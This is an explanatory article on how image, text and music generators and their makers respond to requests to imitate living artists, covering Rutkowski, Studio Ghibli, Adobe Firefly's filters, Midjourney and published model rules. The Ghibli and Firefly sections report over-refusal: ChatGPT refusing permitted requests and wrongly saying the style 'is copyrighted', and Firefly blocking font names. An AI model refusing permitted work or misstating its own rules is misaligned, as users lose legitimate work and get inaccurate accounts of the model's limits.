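# How generative models should respond to requests to imitate living creators

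## What does it mean for a model to imitate a living creator?

Generative models are programs that produce new pictures, text or sound on request, after training on very large collections of existing ones. People often ask them to imitate a particular person's work. MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022) describes a typical case, in which a user asks for a wizard with a sword and an orb of magic fire fighting a dragon, and ends the request with the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish digital artist who has illustrated games such as Dungeons & Dragons. Stable Diffusion, a free image generator then a few weeks old, produced pictures fairly close to his.

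A *living creator* here means an artist, author, musician, designer or other maker who is alive at the time of the request. A *prompt* is the text a user types, and a *named-style request* is a prompt that names a creator or studio to get new work in that manner. *Style* means the features that recur across a creator's works, such as palette, line, rhythm or diction. Named-style requests are common, at least for pictures. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,000 prompts from users of the image generator Midjourney and found one artist's name in 14.7% of them and several names in another 10.8%.

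### What "imitate" can mean

The request for a Rutkowski dragon is for his style rather than a copy of any painting. This matters because copyright covers *protected expression*, the particular form of a work, more readily than the ideas or methods behind it. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes "memorization", where a model replicates a specific training image, from "imitation", where a person's face or an artist's style stays recognisable across varied prompts.

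A measure of style cannot always distinguish imitating a writer from copying their sentences. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, gave six language models writing samples from 100 Amazon reviewers and asked for new reviews in the same style. An imitation passed if its measured distance from the sample was below 0.265, a cut-off between the average distance for two texts by the same person (0.197) and by different people (0.371). Most of the models did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but it reused whole sentences and phrases from the samples, far more than human authors repeat themselves.

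Reproducing a character is different from imitating a style. In the summer of 2022, Mike Taylor, who writes about prompting, asked Midjourney for Super Mario drinking a beer and got a poor likeness. Two years later, in *Beyond Imitation*, Taylor (2024) described the new result as "pixel-perfect". A watercolour of Mario would still reproduce the character even if it had little of Nintendo's usual look, and a model could use that look to draw a newly invented hero without reproducing Mario.

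A *digital replica* is a computer-made imitation of a real person's voice or appearance. Imitating a painter's style is easy to distinguish from making a digital replica, since a model can imitate Rutkowski's paintings without reproducing his face, but the distinction is much harder to draw for singers because the voice is a large part of how their records sound.

Finally, someone can pass new work off as the creator's own. Whether it counts as passing off depends on the signature or credit attached to the work, so an image that is a harmless exercise in one place may be a forgery in another. The practice long predates AI. Gupta and Ishihara describe two criminal cases in which the perpetrators sent text messages in their victims' writing style to mislead investigators.

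### How a name comes to produce a style

Most image generators have been diffusion models, and in these the link between a name and a look forms during training. Developers collect images from the web along with the words that accompany them, such as captions, titles and tags. They add random noise to an image and have the model guess the noise, given the spoiled image and its caption. Tang, Krinsky and Bharati (2025), in *StyleProtect*, write the error that training reduces as the average of

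‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε is the added noise, z_t is a compressed version of the image at noise level t, c is the caption, and ε_θ is the model's guess. The formula has no term for style. But if the word "Rutkowski" keeps turning up beside dreamy, richly textured fantasy landscapes, a model that takes the word into account will guess slightly better than one that ignores it, and training strengthens the connection.

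When a user later types the name, a network called a *text encoder* turns the prompt into lists of numbers. The generator starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of many steps. At every step, its cross-attention layers use these numbers to steer the picture towards whatever accompanied those words in training. The generator does not look up any of the artist's paintings.

A model seems to need only a couple of hundred captioned images to imitate an art style, and a busy illustrator with an online portfolio could easily have that many. Verma and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures for each of several hundred art styles, scored their likeness to the training images, and looked for the number of training images at which the scores jumped. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, the jump came at about 112 images for classical styles and 198 for modern ones. For version 2.1, it came at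 185 and 241. The paper's better-known range of 200 to 600 also covers faces. These figures are estimates from finished models, not from retraining a model with more or fewer pictures, and the method assumes that every picture contributes equally to what the model learns.

The model learns to associate a creator's name with features of their work, and this association can be crude. In *Beyond Starry Night*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted four recent generators with 1,000 neutral scenes "in the style of" Van Gogh. About 55% of the pictures had the swirling sky of *The Starry Night*, whether or not the scene called for it, and about 17% had cypresses. Van Gogh is long dead, as are most of the painters in such experiments, but the mechanism doesn't depend on whether the artist is alive.

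Artists' names in prompts also work less reliably than they used to. Su and colleagues found that an artist's name often had little or no effect in two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, and suspected that filtered training data was the reason. They also found that a name has less effect in a long prompt, even in models that respond to it. In *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, Frochte (2026) generated 66 images for each of 15 artists with FLUX.1-dev and checked which of 89 artists each image most resembled. The intended artist was the closest match for 48% of the La Tour images but for under 3% of those for Van Gogh, Monet or Klimt. One possible explanation is that a model can reproduce a famous motif, such as Van Gogh's swirling skies, and still miss the manner of the work as a whole, though Frochte cautions that a low figure may also reflect faults in the measure.

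Changes in captioning may be part of the reason. Developers now have other models write many of the captions, and these models may be unable to identify who made a picture. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes original web captions as a vital source of names (its examples are plants and cartoon properties) that machine-written captions often lack. MOSI.AI's *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) gives a ratio of 20 original captions to 80 machine-written ones where both exist. In that system, GPT-6 also expands the user's request into a detailed specification before generation, so the image model may receive a description instead of a name.

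### Text and music

A language model can connect a name with a style without a separate encoder, because it learns to predict the next piece of text and an author's habits help make text predictable. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed this in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* by training GPT-2, a small early model, from scratch on one author at a time. Each copy predicted unseen passages by its own author better than passages by the others. A large model's training data includes the work of many authors and what critics and readers wrote about them, so a name in the prompt shifts its predictions towards that author's habits.

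Models should be better at imitating famous writers than ordinary ones. Gupta and Ishihara, who got poor results with ordinary reviewers, note that models can draw on the large public record of well-known writers. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also found that models struggle to imitate everyday authors, even when given five writing samples. A novelist with many books and a thousand reviews is much more exposed to imitation than either experiment suggests.

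Music generators learn from recordings paired with words. Suno and Udio, two popular services, reportedly trained on large music collections labeled with tags and descriptors (*Semantic and Semiotic Interplays in Text-to-Audio AI*, 2025). An artist's name can work as another tag. Nagarajan and Dong tested this in *The Name-Free Gap* (2025) on MusicGen-small, an open model, using the singer Billie Eilish and the pianist Ludovico Einaudi. Adding the artist's name to a plain prompt generally moved the output closer to real recordings than anything else they tried.

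### Three routes that need no name

In the same experiment, Nagarajan and Dong had GPT-5 suggest short descriptors for each musician, such as "breathy lead timbre" and "sub-bass pulses" for Eilish. These recovered much of the effect of the name, and on one measure for Eilish they did better than the name. The test covered two musicians and used computed similarity with no listeners, so it is weak evidence of what a fan would hear. *The Artist is Present* (2025) reports, from listening, that general descriptive terms led Udio to produce vocals very like those of Justin Vernon, the singer of Bon Iver, in some outputs though not all. A request that described a style thus came close to producing a digital replica. Taylor recommends describing a style instead of naming its maker, partly because this leaves more room for originality, but someone who wants the closest possible match can use the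 same technique.

A user can also upload a *reference image*, a picture for the model to follow, with or without saying who made it. In *The Art That Poses Back*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) took three works from each of twelve contemporary artists and had ChatGPT make two new pieces based on each one. The prompt did not name the artist but asked for the artist to be recognisable. The artists gave the results 3.58 out of 10 for recognition of their own style. On the computed measures, the new pieces reproduced colour and texture well and composition much less well, but part of that gap arose because the prompt had asked for a different composition. Artists are also demanding judges of imitations of their own work, and a client looking for something cheap might be satisfied with less.

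*Fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, takes more effort and gives more control. In the DreamBooth method, the user supplies a few pictures and trains the model to connect them with an otherwise meaningless word, such as "sks". The prompt "a dog in sks style" then produces the look. Tang and colleagues cite the American illustrator Hollie Mengert, whose style someone captured this way from a small set of her works and then shared without attribution. Fine-tuning can also make an artist's name work in a prompt when it had no effect before. In Frochte's tests, no picture for Monet ranked closest to Monet before fine-tuning, and 27% did afterwards. For Hokusai, the figure rose from zero to only 8%. The method also works for prose. In *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam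 and colleagues (2025) tied single tokens to novelists such as Austen and Dickens.

A rule based only on names therefore covers one of the four routes. That route may well be the most used, since typing a name takes no skill.

### Greg Rutkowski in 2022

Rutkowski's case set the terms of the argument, though the software has changed a great deal since. In September 2022, the website Lexica tracked more than 10 million Stable Diffusion images and their prompts. MIT Technology Review reported that his name had been used as a prompt about 93,000 times, compared with roughly 2,000 or fewer each for Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci. Hyperallergic's *He's Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* repeated the figure from the same Lexica count. PC Gamer later published Rutkowski's own claim of more than 400,000 uses.

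It helped that he was prolific and that much of his work was available in good quality on ArtStation, a portfolio site from which scrapers took many of the images. He had added English descriptions for people who use screen readers, which happened to supply the paired text and images that training required. His name had also appeared as an example prompt in Disco Diffusion, an earlier generator.

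Many people who typed Rutkowski's name may not have wanted a picture in his style. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* (2022), a study of how hobbyists wrote prompts, found that they often used "by Greg Rutkowski" as a "quality booster", much as they used "award-winning" or "highly detailed". A sample prompt in *Prompting AI Art* (2023) adds his name, Thomas Kinkade's and "trending on artstation" to a description of a lighthouse in a sea of blood. His name had appeared alongside polished, detailed pictures in the training data, so adding it to a prompt made almost any image more polished. The 93,000 figure is therefore a poor count of people trying to copy him. That is less reassuring for Rutkowski, because someone with a trained eye could still recognize his style in the results.

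He was surprised at first, and thought the attention might bring him new audiences. Then he searched for his name and found pictures labelled with it that he had not made. After a month of this, he told MIT Technology Review that within a year he would probably be unable to find his own work online. He did not blame the users, for whom it was "a cool experiment", but he saw a threat to his career and those of other artists.

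In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, and prompts with Rutkowski's name stopped producing his style. Users assumed that the company had removed his work from the training data, but its founder, Emad Mostaque, denied this in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He said the company had replaced OpenAI's text encoder with an open one, and that the data behind the old encoder had contained far more artists and celebrities. Fortune (2022) carried the same explanation, also from Mostaque, so it rests on the company's word. The explanation is plausible, because a picture can stay in the training data while the model no longer links it to the artist's name. Verma and colleagues, who also suspected the encoder, found that version 2.1 needed more images of a style than its predecessors did to imitate it. Rutkowski had asked Stability AI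 to take his work out, but after the change someone built an image generator specifically for his style, Harrison Dupré reports in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*.

### Why "living"

Artnet News' *'A.I. Should Exclude Living Artists From Its Database,' Says One Painter* (2022) reported Rutkowski's demand, and many later proposals also distinguish living artists from dead ones. One reason is that a living creator, unlike Van Gogh, can usually still lose commissions. Taylor imagines the makers of Magic: The Gathering adding Rutkowski's name to a prompt when they would otherwise have hired him for the next set of illustrations. Taylor and co-authors acted on this concern in a textbook on prompting by replacing every living artist in their examples with something in the public domain.

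The other reason is that a living creator can consent to imitation, refuse it, or name a price, and can change their mind when the technology changes. After the creator dies, only heirs or an estate can answer, and for older artists there may be nobody to ask. Some rules have used a date instead of whether the artist is alive. For example, instructions that users extracted from ChatGPT, which Taylor quotes, allowed an artist's name only if the artist's latest work came before 1912.

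## What do image generators do when a prompt names an artist or a studio?

A company can deal with a named-style request in two ways. It can write terms that bind the user, such as a promise not to infringe anyone's rights, and act if somebody complains. It can also limit the system so that the picture never appears. Such limits include a *refusal*, where the model or a filter around it declines the request, and *prompt rewriting*, where the system changes the prompt before generating the image, for example by replacing a name with a description. A *blocklist* is a list of names or terms that triggers a refusal or a rewrite. OpenAI and Adobe limit their systems when a prompt names certain artists. Midjourney and Google rely more on terms for users. Stability AI lets people download its models, so it has little control over how they use them.

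### OpenAI's refusal for living artists

OpenAI's rule dates from October 2023, when the company added its image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI's report on the model's risks, safeguards and test results, acknowledges that the model could produce pictures resembling some artists' work when a prompt named them, and that this had raised concerns among creative people. In response, OpenAI added a refusal for when a user requests an image in the style of a living artist. It also promised a blocklist of living artists' names, which it would update as needed.

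OpenAI used several filters between the user's request and the finished picture. ChatGPT could decline to pass a request on. Classifiers (programs that sort text or images into categories) checked for messages that broke OpenAI's policies, and blocklists caught particular words. ChatGPT also rewrote the user's prompt, removing public figures' names and making branded objects generic. Image classifiers could then block the picture itself. For artists' styles, the card mentions only the refusal and the blocklist, both of which act on the request. If a prompt without a name produced something very like a living artist's work, it is not clear that any of these filters would have caught it.

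The card illustrates the point with two pictures of a cat "with abstract features and bright, bold colors", one from a prompt that called it Picasso-inspired and one from the same prompt without the name. Picasso died in 1973, so a rule about living artists would not have covered him. In practice, the restriction was wider than the card suggests. Willison (2023) quotes instructions for DALL·E 3 to replace the names of artists who had worked within the past 100 years, including Picasso and Frida Kahlo, with descriptions.

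OpenAI kept the refusal in March 2025, when it launched 4o image generation, which works inside the GPT-4o model instead of as a separate generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), dated 25 March, describes a system that could also transform images, so a user could upload a holiday photo and ask for it in another style. The passage on artists repeats most of the 2023 wording but explains that OpenAI had opted for "a conservative approach with this version" while it learned how the creative community used the tool, which makes the refusal sound provisional. The passage doesn't mention a blocklist or studios.

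Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, described the rule a little differently at the time. In a statement quoted in BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT's image generation feature gets an upgrade*, he said that OpenAI's policies prevented images that "directly mimic any living artists' work". Read strictly, a ban on mimicking an artist's work is narrower than a ban on mimicking their style, since it might cover only close copies, but Lightcap was probably describing the same rule loosely.

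The refusal affected ordinary users. In *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber complained that a prompt for a street scene no longer worked. Another user pointed out that the prompt asked for the style of Alex Webb, a living photographer, and suggested describing the look instead: layered composition, dramatic lighting, deep shadows, several people at different depths. This explanation came from a user, not OpenAI, but it fits the written rule. The suggested prompt also shows how users can still request a style without naming the artist.

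A filter that looks for names can also miss requests that use reference images. Dinu and colleagues gave ChatGPT artists' works along with a prompt that contained no names, so such a filter would have found nothing.

Neither OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) mentions artists' styles, so it is less clear whether the 2025 rule still applies.

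### The Studio Ghibli trend

Almost as soon as 4o image generation came out, users filled social media with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house behind *Spirited Away*. Many uploaded personal photos and had ChatGPT redraw them as stills from a Ghibli film. Landymore, in *ChatGPT Starts Blocking Studio Ghibli-Style Images After Trend Goes Viral*, describes one widely shared picture of John F. Kennedy's assassination. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked about the trend and changed his profile picture to what looked like a Ghibli version of himself. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* credits Altman with helping to popularize the trend by demonstrating the feature, and mentions a user who remade the trailer for *The Lord of the Rings* in the same style.

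The addendum, which set out the launch safeguards, had left open whether any of this was allowed. Days later, with the trend already under way, OpenAI responded to press questions with a statement that it would "continue to prevent generations in the style of individual living artists" but did "permit broader studio styles", which people had used for "truly delightful and inspired original fan creations". A spokesperson told 404 Media that the goal was to give users as much creative freedom as possible.

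ChatGPT did not follow the exception consistently. Business Insider reported, and users complained, that it had started refusing Ghibli requests. When The Decoder tried it, some prompts produced a copyright warning and others produced Ghibli-style pictures. The Decoder first described a restriction, then added in an update that the warnings might be an accident of the language model's behaviour. ChatGPT told Futurism, Landymore's outlet, that the studio's art style "is copyrighted" and that it could offer images with similar themes. Altman wrote that "we are refusing some generations that should be allowed" and promised quick fixes, without mentioning Ghibli. OpenAI sent Futurism its existing statement and did not address whether it had told ChatGPT to refuse.

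An accident is the more likely explanation. In the 4o system, the chat model is the first safeguard, and it can decline to start image generation before any other filter sees the request. A model that has learned to be cautious about copyright in general could easily refuse Ghibli requests too, even if nobody at OpenAI wanted it to. This would be *over-refusal*, which means refusing a request that the company's own rules permit. ChatGPT's own explanation is weak evidence either way, because a language model can give a confident but wrong account of its restrictions.

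A more basic objection to the exception is that a studio's style can also be a living artist's. Landymore points out that Hayao Miyazaki, a living artist who directed most of Ghibli's best-known films, pioneered the look people associate with the studio. Under OpenAI's wording, ChatGPT should refuse a prompt that names Miyazaki and accept one that names Ghibli, although both describe nearly the same picture.

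The exception is partly defensible, because an animated film is drawn by a large team in a shared style, which is less clearly one person's than an illustrator's style is. This defence is stronger for a studio with many directors than for one whose public image depends so heavily on a single person. OpenAI's statement also gives no test for when a studio's style is "broader" than an individual's, so an illustrator who trades under a studio name could count as either a studio or an individual. A later section covers whether the exception is justified.

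Miyazaki's opinion of AI became part of the argument. Landymore quotes a 2016 documentary in which Miyazaki called the technology "an insult to life itself" and said he would never want to use it in his work. The remark predates modern image generators by several years, but it gave OpenAI little reason to assume he would welcome the trend.

That week Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at OpenAI, published the most detailed account of the launch policy, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). It described a shift from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at real-world harm. Jang argued that AI lab employees should not decide what other people may create. Jang thought it too easy to weigh small everyday pleasures against a hypothetical worst case, as when staff asked whether users really needed better memes if someone might use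 them to hurt people. Restrictions also prevent good uses, and nobody sees this loss.

Jang's examples were public figures, "offensive" content, hate symbols and minors, with stronger protection for anyone under 18. For public figures, OpenAI set up an opt-out list so that it would not have to judge who was important enough to protect. A famous living painter therefore had to ask OpenAI to stop pictures of their face, although imitations of their paintings were refused automatically. Jang did not discuss artists or studios in the post. Her reasoning fits the studio exception fairly well, but it fits the living-artist refusal less well, because that is a blanket refusal and requires someone, or the model, to decide who counts as an artist.

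The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* questioned whether Jang's account was complete. It cited competition from xAI, whose Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images, and US political pressure against content moderation. It also noted that Jang had not commented on copyright. The article gave no direct evidence that either pressure shaped the policy on styles, though both could plausibly have made OpenAI less willing to refuse more requests.

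### Adobe blocks more names, less predictably

Adobe's Firefly seems to treat studios the way OpenAI treats living artists. In October 2024, a user asked it for a gorilla samurai among cherry blossoms and added "Studio Ghibli" and "by Makoto Shinkai" (Shinkai is a living Japanese director). Firefly showed a warning that did not identify the problem. In rustylhenderson (2024), *Great images but the "uh oh" monkey is killing me*, a forum manager removed terms including both names, and the prompt worked. Because the manager removed both names together, the exchange doesn't show that "Studio Ghibli" alone would trigger the warning. A volunteer expert on the forum said it would, since Adobe forbids "in the style of" images altogether.

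Firefly's filter does not separate living artists from dead ones. chrisegger (2024), in *One or more words may not meet User Guidelines and were removed*, uploaded a sketch of a cat and asked for it in various styles. The names Van Gogh and Picasso produced an error, while Rembrandt and Miró worked. Van Gogh died in 1890 and Miró in 1983, so a rule based on dates would have allowed Van Gogh first. A volunteer suggested that trademarks in the names explained the difference. Someone else tried the Miró prompt and got an arty cat that looked nothing like a Miró, so Firefly may accept an artist's name without imitating the artist's style. The word "cubism" worked in place of "Picasso".

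A rule that treats living and dead artists differently depends on facts that users get wrong and that change over time. In thisisirrational (2025), *review of Firefly*, a user complained that Firefly had rejected a prompt naming artists the user thought were long dead. A volunteer expert replied that one of them, Guido Borelli, was alive, and that it would be very hard to keep a list of all existing artists and the rights attached to each. This is not Adobe's official explanation, but the user's mistake about Borelli supports it.

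Blocking every artist's name can also block prompts that use those names for something else. tricia_3437 (2025), in *Firefly has lots of work to catch up to current state-of-the-art*, reported that the names of font families in a design brief triggered the error "Artist name detected". Many typefaces carry their designers' names, so the filter may have been matching words without regard to context. According to the error message, artists' names did not meet Adobe's user guidelines. The version of those guidelines dated 15 May 2026 contains no such rule, though it does prohibit reference images that include someone else's copyrighted work and prompts designed to generate copyrighted or trademarked content. Adobe's help page *Prompts can't be processed* (February 2026) advises only rewording the prompt in line with the guidelines, which wouldn't help a user find out which names the filter catches.

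Adobe Stock, the company's image marketplace, has a much clearer rule, but it applies to sellers, not to the model. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bars sellers of AI-generated work from using an artist's name in the prompt, title or keywords. Its examples include Banksy, the painter Yayoi Kusama and the architect Frank Gehry. The ban also covers the names of films, comics and designs, and phrases such as "inspired by" and "in the tradition of". It does not distinguish between living and dead artists. Some editorial illustrations are exempt, but not generated ones. Adobe can check titles and keywords itself, but when a picture comes from another company's generator, it presumably has to take the seller's word about the prompt.

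Adobe gives both ethical and commercial reasons. In *Commitments to creators*, it says that it trains Firefly on licensed and public-domain content, that taking creators' work from the web without permission is unfair, and that it has proposed a federal law against harmful AI imitation of artists' style and work. Adobe also promises business customers that it will cover certain legal claims over Firefly's output, which gives it good reason to block risky prompts.

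These assurances do not cover everything in the Firefly app. Adobe's help menu lists FLUX, Gemini, GPT Image and Imagen as alternatives to Adobe's own models. Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'* reports that Adobe calls its Firefly models commercially safe but distinguishes them from the Firefly app, which also offers other companies' models. An artist who trusts the Firefly name may not notice this distinction.

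### Midjourney and Google leave more to the user

Midjourney has strict rules against infringement but doesn't mention style. Its *Terms of Service*, effective from 27 May 2026, forbid people to use Midjourney "to try to violate the intellectual property rights of others", which can lead to legal action or a permanent ban. Users are responsible for everything they enter and generate, and they must cover Midjourney's costs if their use leads to a claim against the company. According to Open Terms Archive's *Midjourney strengthens policies on intellectual property infringements*, an earlier version mentioned legal action only where an infringement cost Midjourney money.

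Neither the terms nor Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* restrict naming an artist or studio. The guidelines forbid misleading people about the nature or source of an image, which would cover selling a generated picture as a living painter's own work. Midjourney also blocks some inputs automatically, but under the guidelines a prompt that gets through is not necessarily allowed. A user who types a living artist's name and gets a good imitation therefore knows only that no filter stopped the prompt. Whether the request broke the terms depends on whether the law protects what the user copied.

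The prompts collected by Su and colleagues showed that Midjourney users routinely include artists' names. Midlibrary's *How to apply any style to any prompt in Midjourney AI*, an independent guide, tests names by adding them to nine standard prompts and finds that some give excellent results with six or seven of them.

Midjourney may have planned for prompts that name artists. Air & Space Magazine's *Viral Lists Reveal Artists Whose Work May Have Trained an A.I. Art Generator* describes a list of 4,700 artists that was an exhibit in a lawsuit against Midjourney and other companies, and a spreadsheet called "Midjourney Style List" with some 16,000 "proposed additions". Midjourney's founder, David Holz, purportedly shared the list on the chat service Discord in 2022. It included living and dead artists, many of them not famous. If the attribution is right, the company then regarded artists'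 names as something to add to its product.

Google's help page *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* is closer to Midjourney's terms than to OpenAI's refusal. It tells users not to violate other people's copyright or privacy, and warns that Gemini may remove images when Google's systems detect a possible breach of its terms. The page has no rule against using artists' names. For style, it suggests words for a medium or a look, such as "charcoal drawing" or "watercolor painting", which may lead some users away from naming artists.

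### Do companies with lawyers get more protection?

In December 2025, Google blocked image prompts for Disney's characters after Disney sent it a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand that usually precedes a lawsuit. TechRadar's *Disney just shut down AI image prompts for its characters* quotes Disney's accusation that Google's models behaved like a "virtual vending machine" for its property. A three-year agreement, reported on 11 December, licensed OpenAI to generate more than 250 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars.

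Android Authority confirmed in *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* that Gemini was still producing Disney characters on 13 and 23 December. By February 2026, Gemini and Nano Banana, Google's image model, refused both explicit and indirect requests for them, citing "concerns from third-party content providers". The reporters could still generate Shrek, who belongs to DreamWorks and NBCUniversal.

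The contrast with individual artists comes partly from what each is trying to protect. Disney complained about characters such as Elsa and Yoda, and copyright covers a character more readily than a way of painting. But that cannot explain why Disney's characters disappeared and Shrek did not, since Shrek also belongs to a large company. The obvious difference is that Disney sent a letter. This is a single comparison from one round of testing, and Google's wider business with Disney may have mattered too, but it suggests that Google's block came from a powerful owner's complaint rather than a general rule about protected characters.

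The complaint procedures also favour owners of particular works. To use Midjourney's takedown form, the sender must identify the copyrighted work and the infringing material, and make a statement under penalty of perjury. An illustrator whose style appears in thousands of pictures, none of them a copy, has no copied work to identify. Disney could also license its characters to OpenAI, and it is hard to see how one illustrator could negotiate a similar deal alone.

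Enforcement of a written ban on using artists' names may depend on somebody complaining. Adobe Stock already had such a ban when the estate of the photographer Ansel Adams found AI images for sale there as "Ansel Adams-style". PetaPixel's *Adobe Removes AI Images in the ‘Style of Ansel Adams’ After Complaint* (2024) reports that Adobe took the images down after the estate objected in public. The estate objected to the use of Adams's name to sell products, and called the prompt and the training data "separate issues". Digital Trends quotes the estate as also demanding that Adobe stop "putting the onus on individual artists/artists' estates" to police the site. Most working artists could not attract the press attention available to an estate with a famous name.

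OpenAI's policy protects the style of a living artist, even one who has never hired a lawyer, but leaves Studio Ghibli's style open to imitation. This is the main evidence against a simple division between strong companies and weak individuals. An individual can do better than a studio when the AI developer has a general rule in the individual's favour. Without such a rule, being able to threaten a lawsuit seems to help a good deal.

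### Models that people can download

These filters depend on the company running the model on its own computers, where it sees each request. Anyone can download the trained numbers that make up an *open-weight* model and run it at home without the maker's filters, and the maker cannot update a blocklist on their machines. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion is the best-known example among image generators. The licence for its first public version forbade uses such as harassing people and exploiting minors, but had no clause on artists' styles.

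The model itself can also limit imitation. When Stable Diffusion 2.0 stopped responding to Greg Rutkowski's name, the effect for a casual user was much like a refusal, though the company attributed the change to a new text encoder, not a policy on living artists. Unlike a filter on a company's server, a weak link between a name and a style remains when people download the model. But the link is easy to restore, as happened in Rutkowski's case.

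The table separates what each company asks of users from what its system does.

| Company or service | Terms that bind the user | Limit on the system | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | General usage policies | Refusal for living artists' styles (2023 and 2025 system cards); studio styles allowed | Concerns in the creative community; creative freedom for users |
| Google Gemini | Respect copyright and privacy | Disney characters blocked in February 2026; no rule on artists' names on its image help page | "Concerns from third-party content providers" |
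| Midjourney | No infringement; no misleading people about an image's source | Some inputs blocked automatically; no published rule on artists' names | None for leaving names unrestricted |
| Adobe Firefly | No prompts or reference images that infringe | Blocks many artists' names, living and dead, but inconsistently | Fairness to creators; safe commercial use |
| Adobe Stock | Sellers may not use artists' names in prompts, titles or keywords | None on the generator; Adobe can remove listings | Protection of artists' names and styles |
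| Stability AI (open weights) | First licence barred various harmful uses, with no clause on style | Names work poorly in some versions; users can train styles back in | A new text encoder, in the case of version 2.0 |

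## Are requests for prose and music handled differently from requests for pictures?

The published rules for chat models are mainly about copying. OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models not to reproduce existing texts such as song lyrics, but their published examples don't cover *pastiche*, a new piece of writing that deliberately imitates an author's manner. A user can therefore probably get a short story in the manner of a living novelist from a company whose image generator would refuse to imitate a living painter. Music generators fall in between. They have filtered artists' names, but this does much less to stop the music from sounding like the artist.

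### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), first published in 2024, sets out how the company wants its models to behave, mostly as instructions addressed to the model. The first version included the rule "Respect creators and their rights". OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists this rule alongside complying with the law and protecting people's privacy, and separately from default behaviours such as asking clarifying questions.

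thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a blogger's commentary on that version, quotes the wording: the assistant "must respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights". On its own, "respect creators" could easily cover imitation, since plenty of illustrators find it disrespectful when someone copies their style. OpenAI's two examples point to something narrower. In one, a user wants the lyrics of a song, and in the other, the text of an article behind a paywall. Both users want a text that already exists. The February 2025 version used the same kinds of example, and a comment on thezvi's blog quotes the first, a plain request for the lyrics to a named song by a named artist.

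The examples matter because "respect" alone is too vague to show what would break the rule. A model that learned the rule from these two examples would refuse to recite a song, but would have no clear reason to refuse to write a new one in the same songwriter's style.

Later changes don't seem to have affected this. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update of 18 August 2026 on how models should relate to teenagers, handle false premises and describe their own limits. None of the listed changes concerns creators, but OpenAI also made "a few other small changes" that it didn't list.

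OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target, so it isn't a record of what ChatGPT actually does. A model may still refuse a pastiche that the Spec permits, just as ChatGPT refused some Ghibli-style pictures that OpenAI's policy allowed.

### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, lists helping someone violate intellectual property rights among the things Claude should avoid. That clearly covers copying out a new novel. Whether it covers pastiche depends on whether the law gives authors any rights in a style.

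Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules. They think firm rules make most sense when mistakes would be very serious, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a flexible policy would reward people for manipulating the model. They also think unhelpfulness has real downsides and is never automatically safe. These views seem to favour writing the pastiche, since the person asking is often a student or a fan, and one page of imitation does little harm on its own. But their constitution also leaves room for more specific guidelines that reflect legal constraints or the company's reputation, and these can be much stricter.

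### What Claude's instructions forbid

Anthropic's most detailed published rules on creators' works are in a *system prompt*, the instructions that a company places before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (1 September 2026) prohibits Claude from reproducing lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles, "in whole or in part". The prohibition covers even a chorus or a last line, as well as a melody written out note by note.

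Several parts of the ban are meant to stop users from getting around it. After one refusal, Claude keeps refusing narrower or reworded versions for the rest of the conversation. If a user claims that a poem is old enough to be out of copyright, Claude relies on what it knows about the poem's date. It also won't reproduce lines that someone pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song. This is consistent with the constitution, under which the risk of manipulation can justify a firm rule. However, Claude could also refuse a songwriter who really is working on their own lyrics line by line. The prompt is less strict about pictures, since it allows a person's own artwork.

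For lyrics and poems, the rule depends on the date of publication, not on whether the writer is alive. Claude may recite work first published before 1929, such as Keats's poems, but not a poem from 1950, even if the poet died long ago. The cut-off is slightly cautious, since by 2026 US copyright had expired on works published through 1930. OpenAI's refusal to imitate living artists, by contrast, protects a person's whole manner of working, but only while that person is alive.

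Claude has no dedicated image generator, but it can draw by writing code, for example in SVG, a format that describes shapes as text, so the prompt covers drawings too. Claude does not copy a specific artwork, book cover or logo, and it does not draw known characters, whatever the pose, colours or style. It judges a request by how the finished picture would look as a whole, not by the names in the request. In one of the prompt's examples, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog running really fast. The parent never mentions the video-game character Sonic, but Claude recognises him, declines, and draws a skateboarding axolotl instead.

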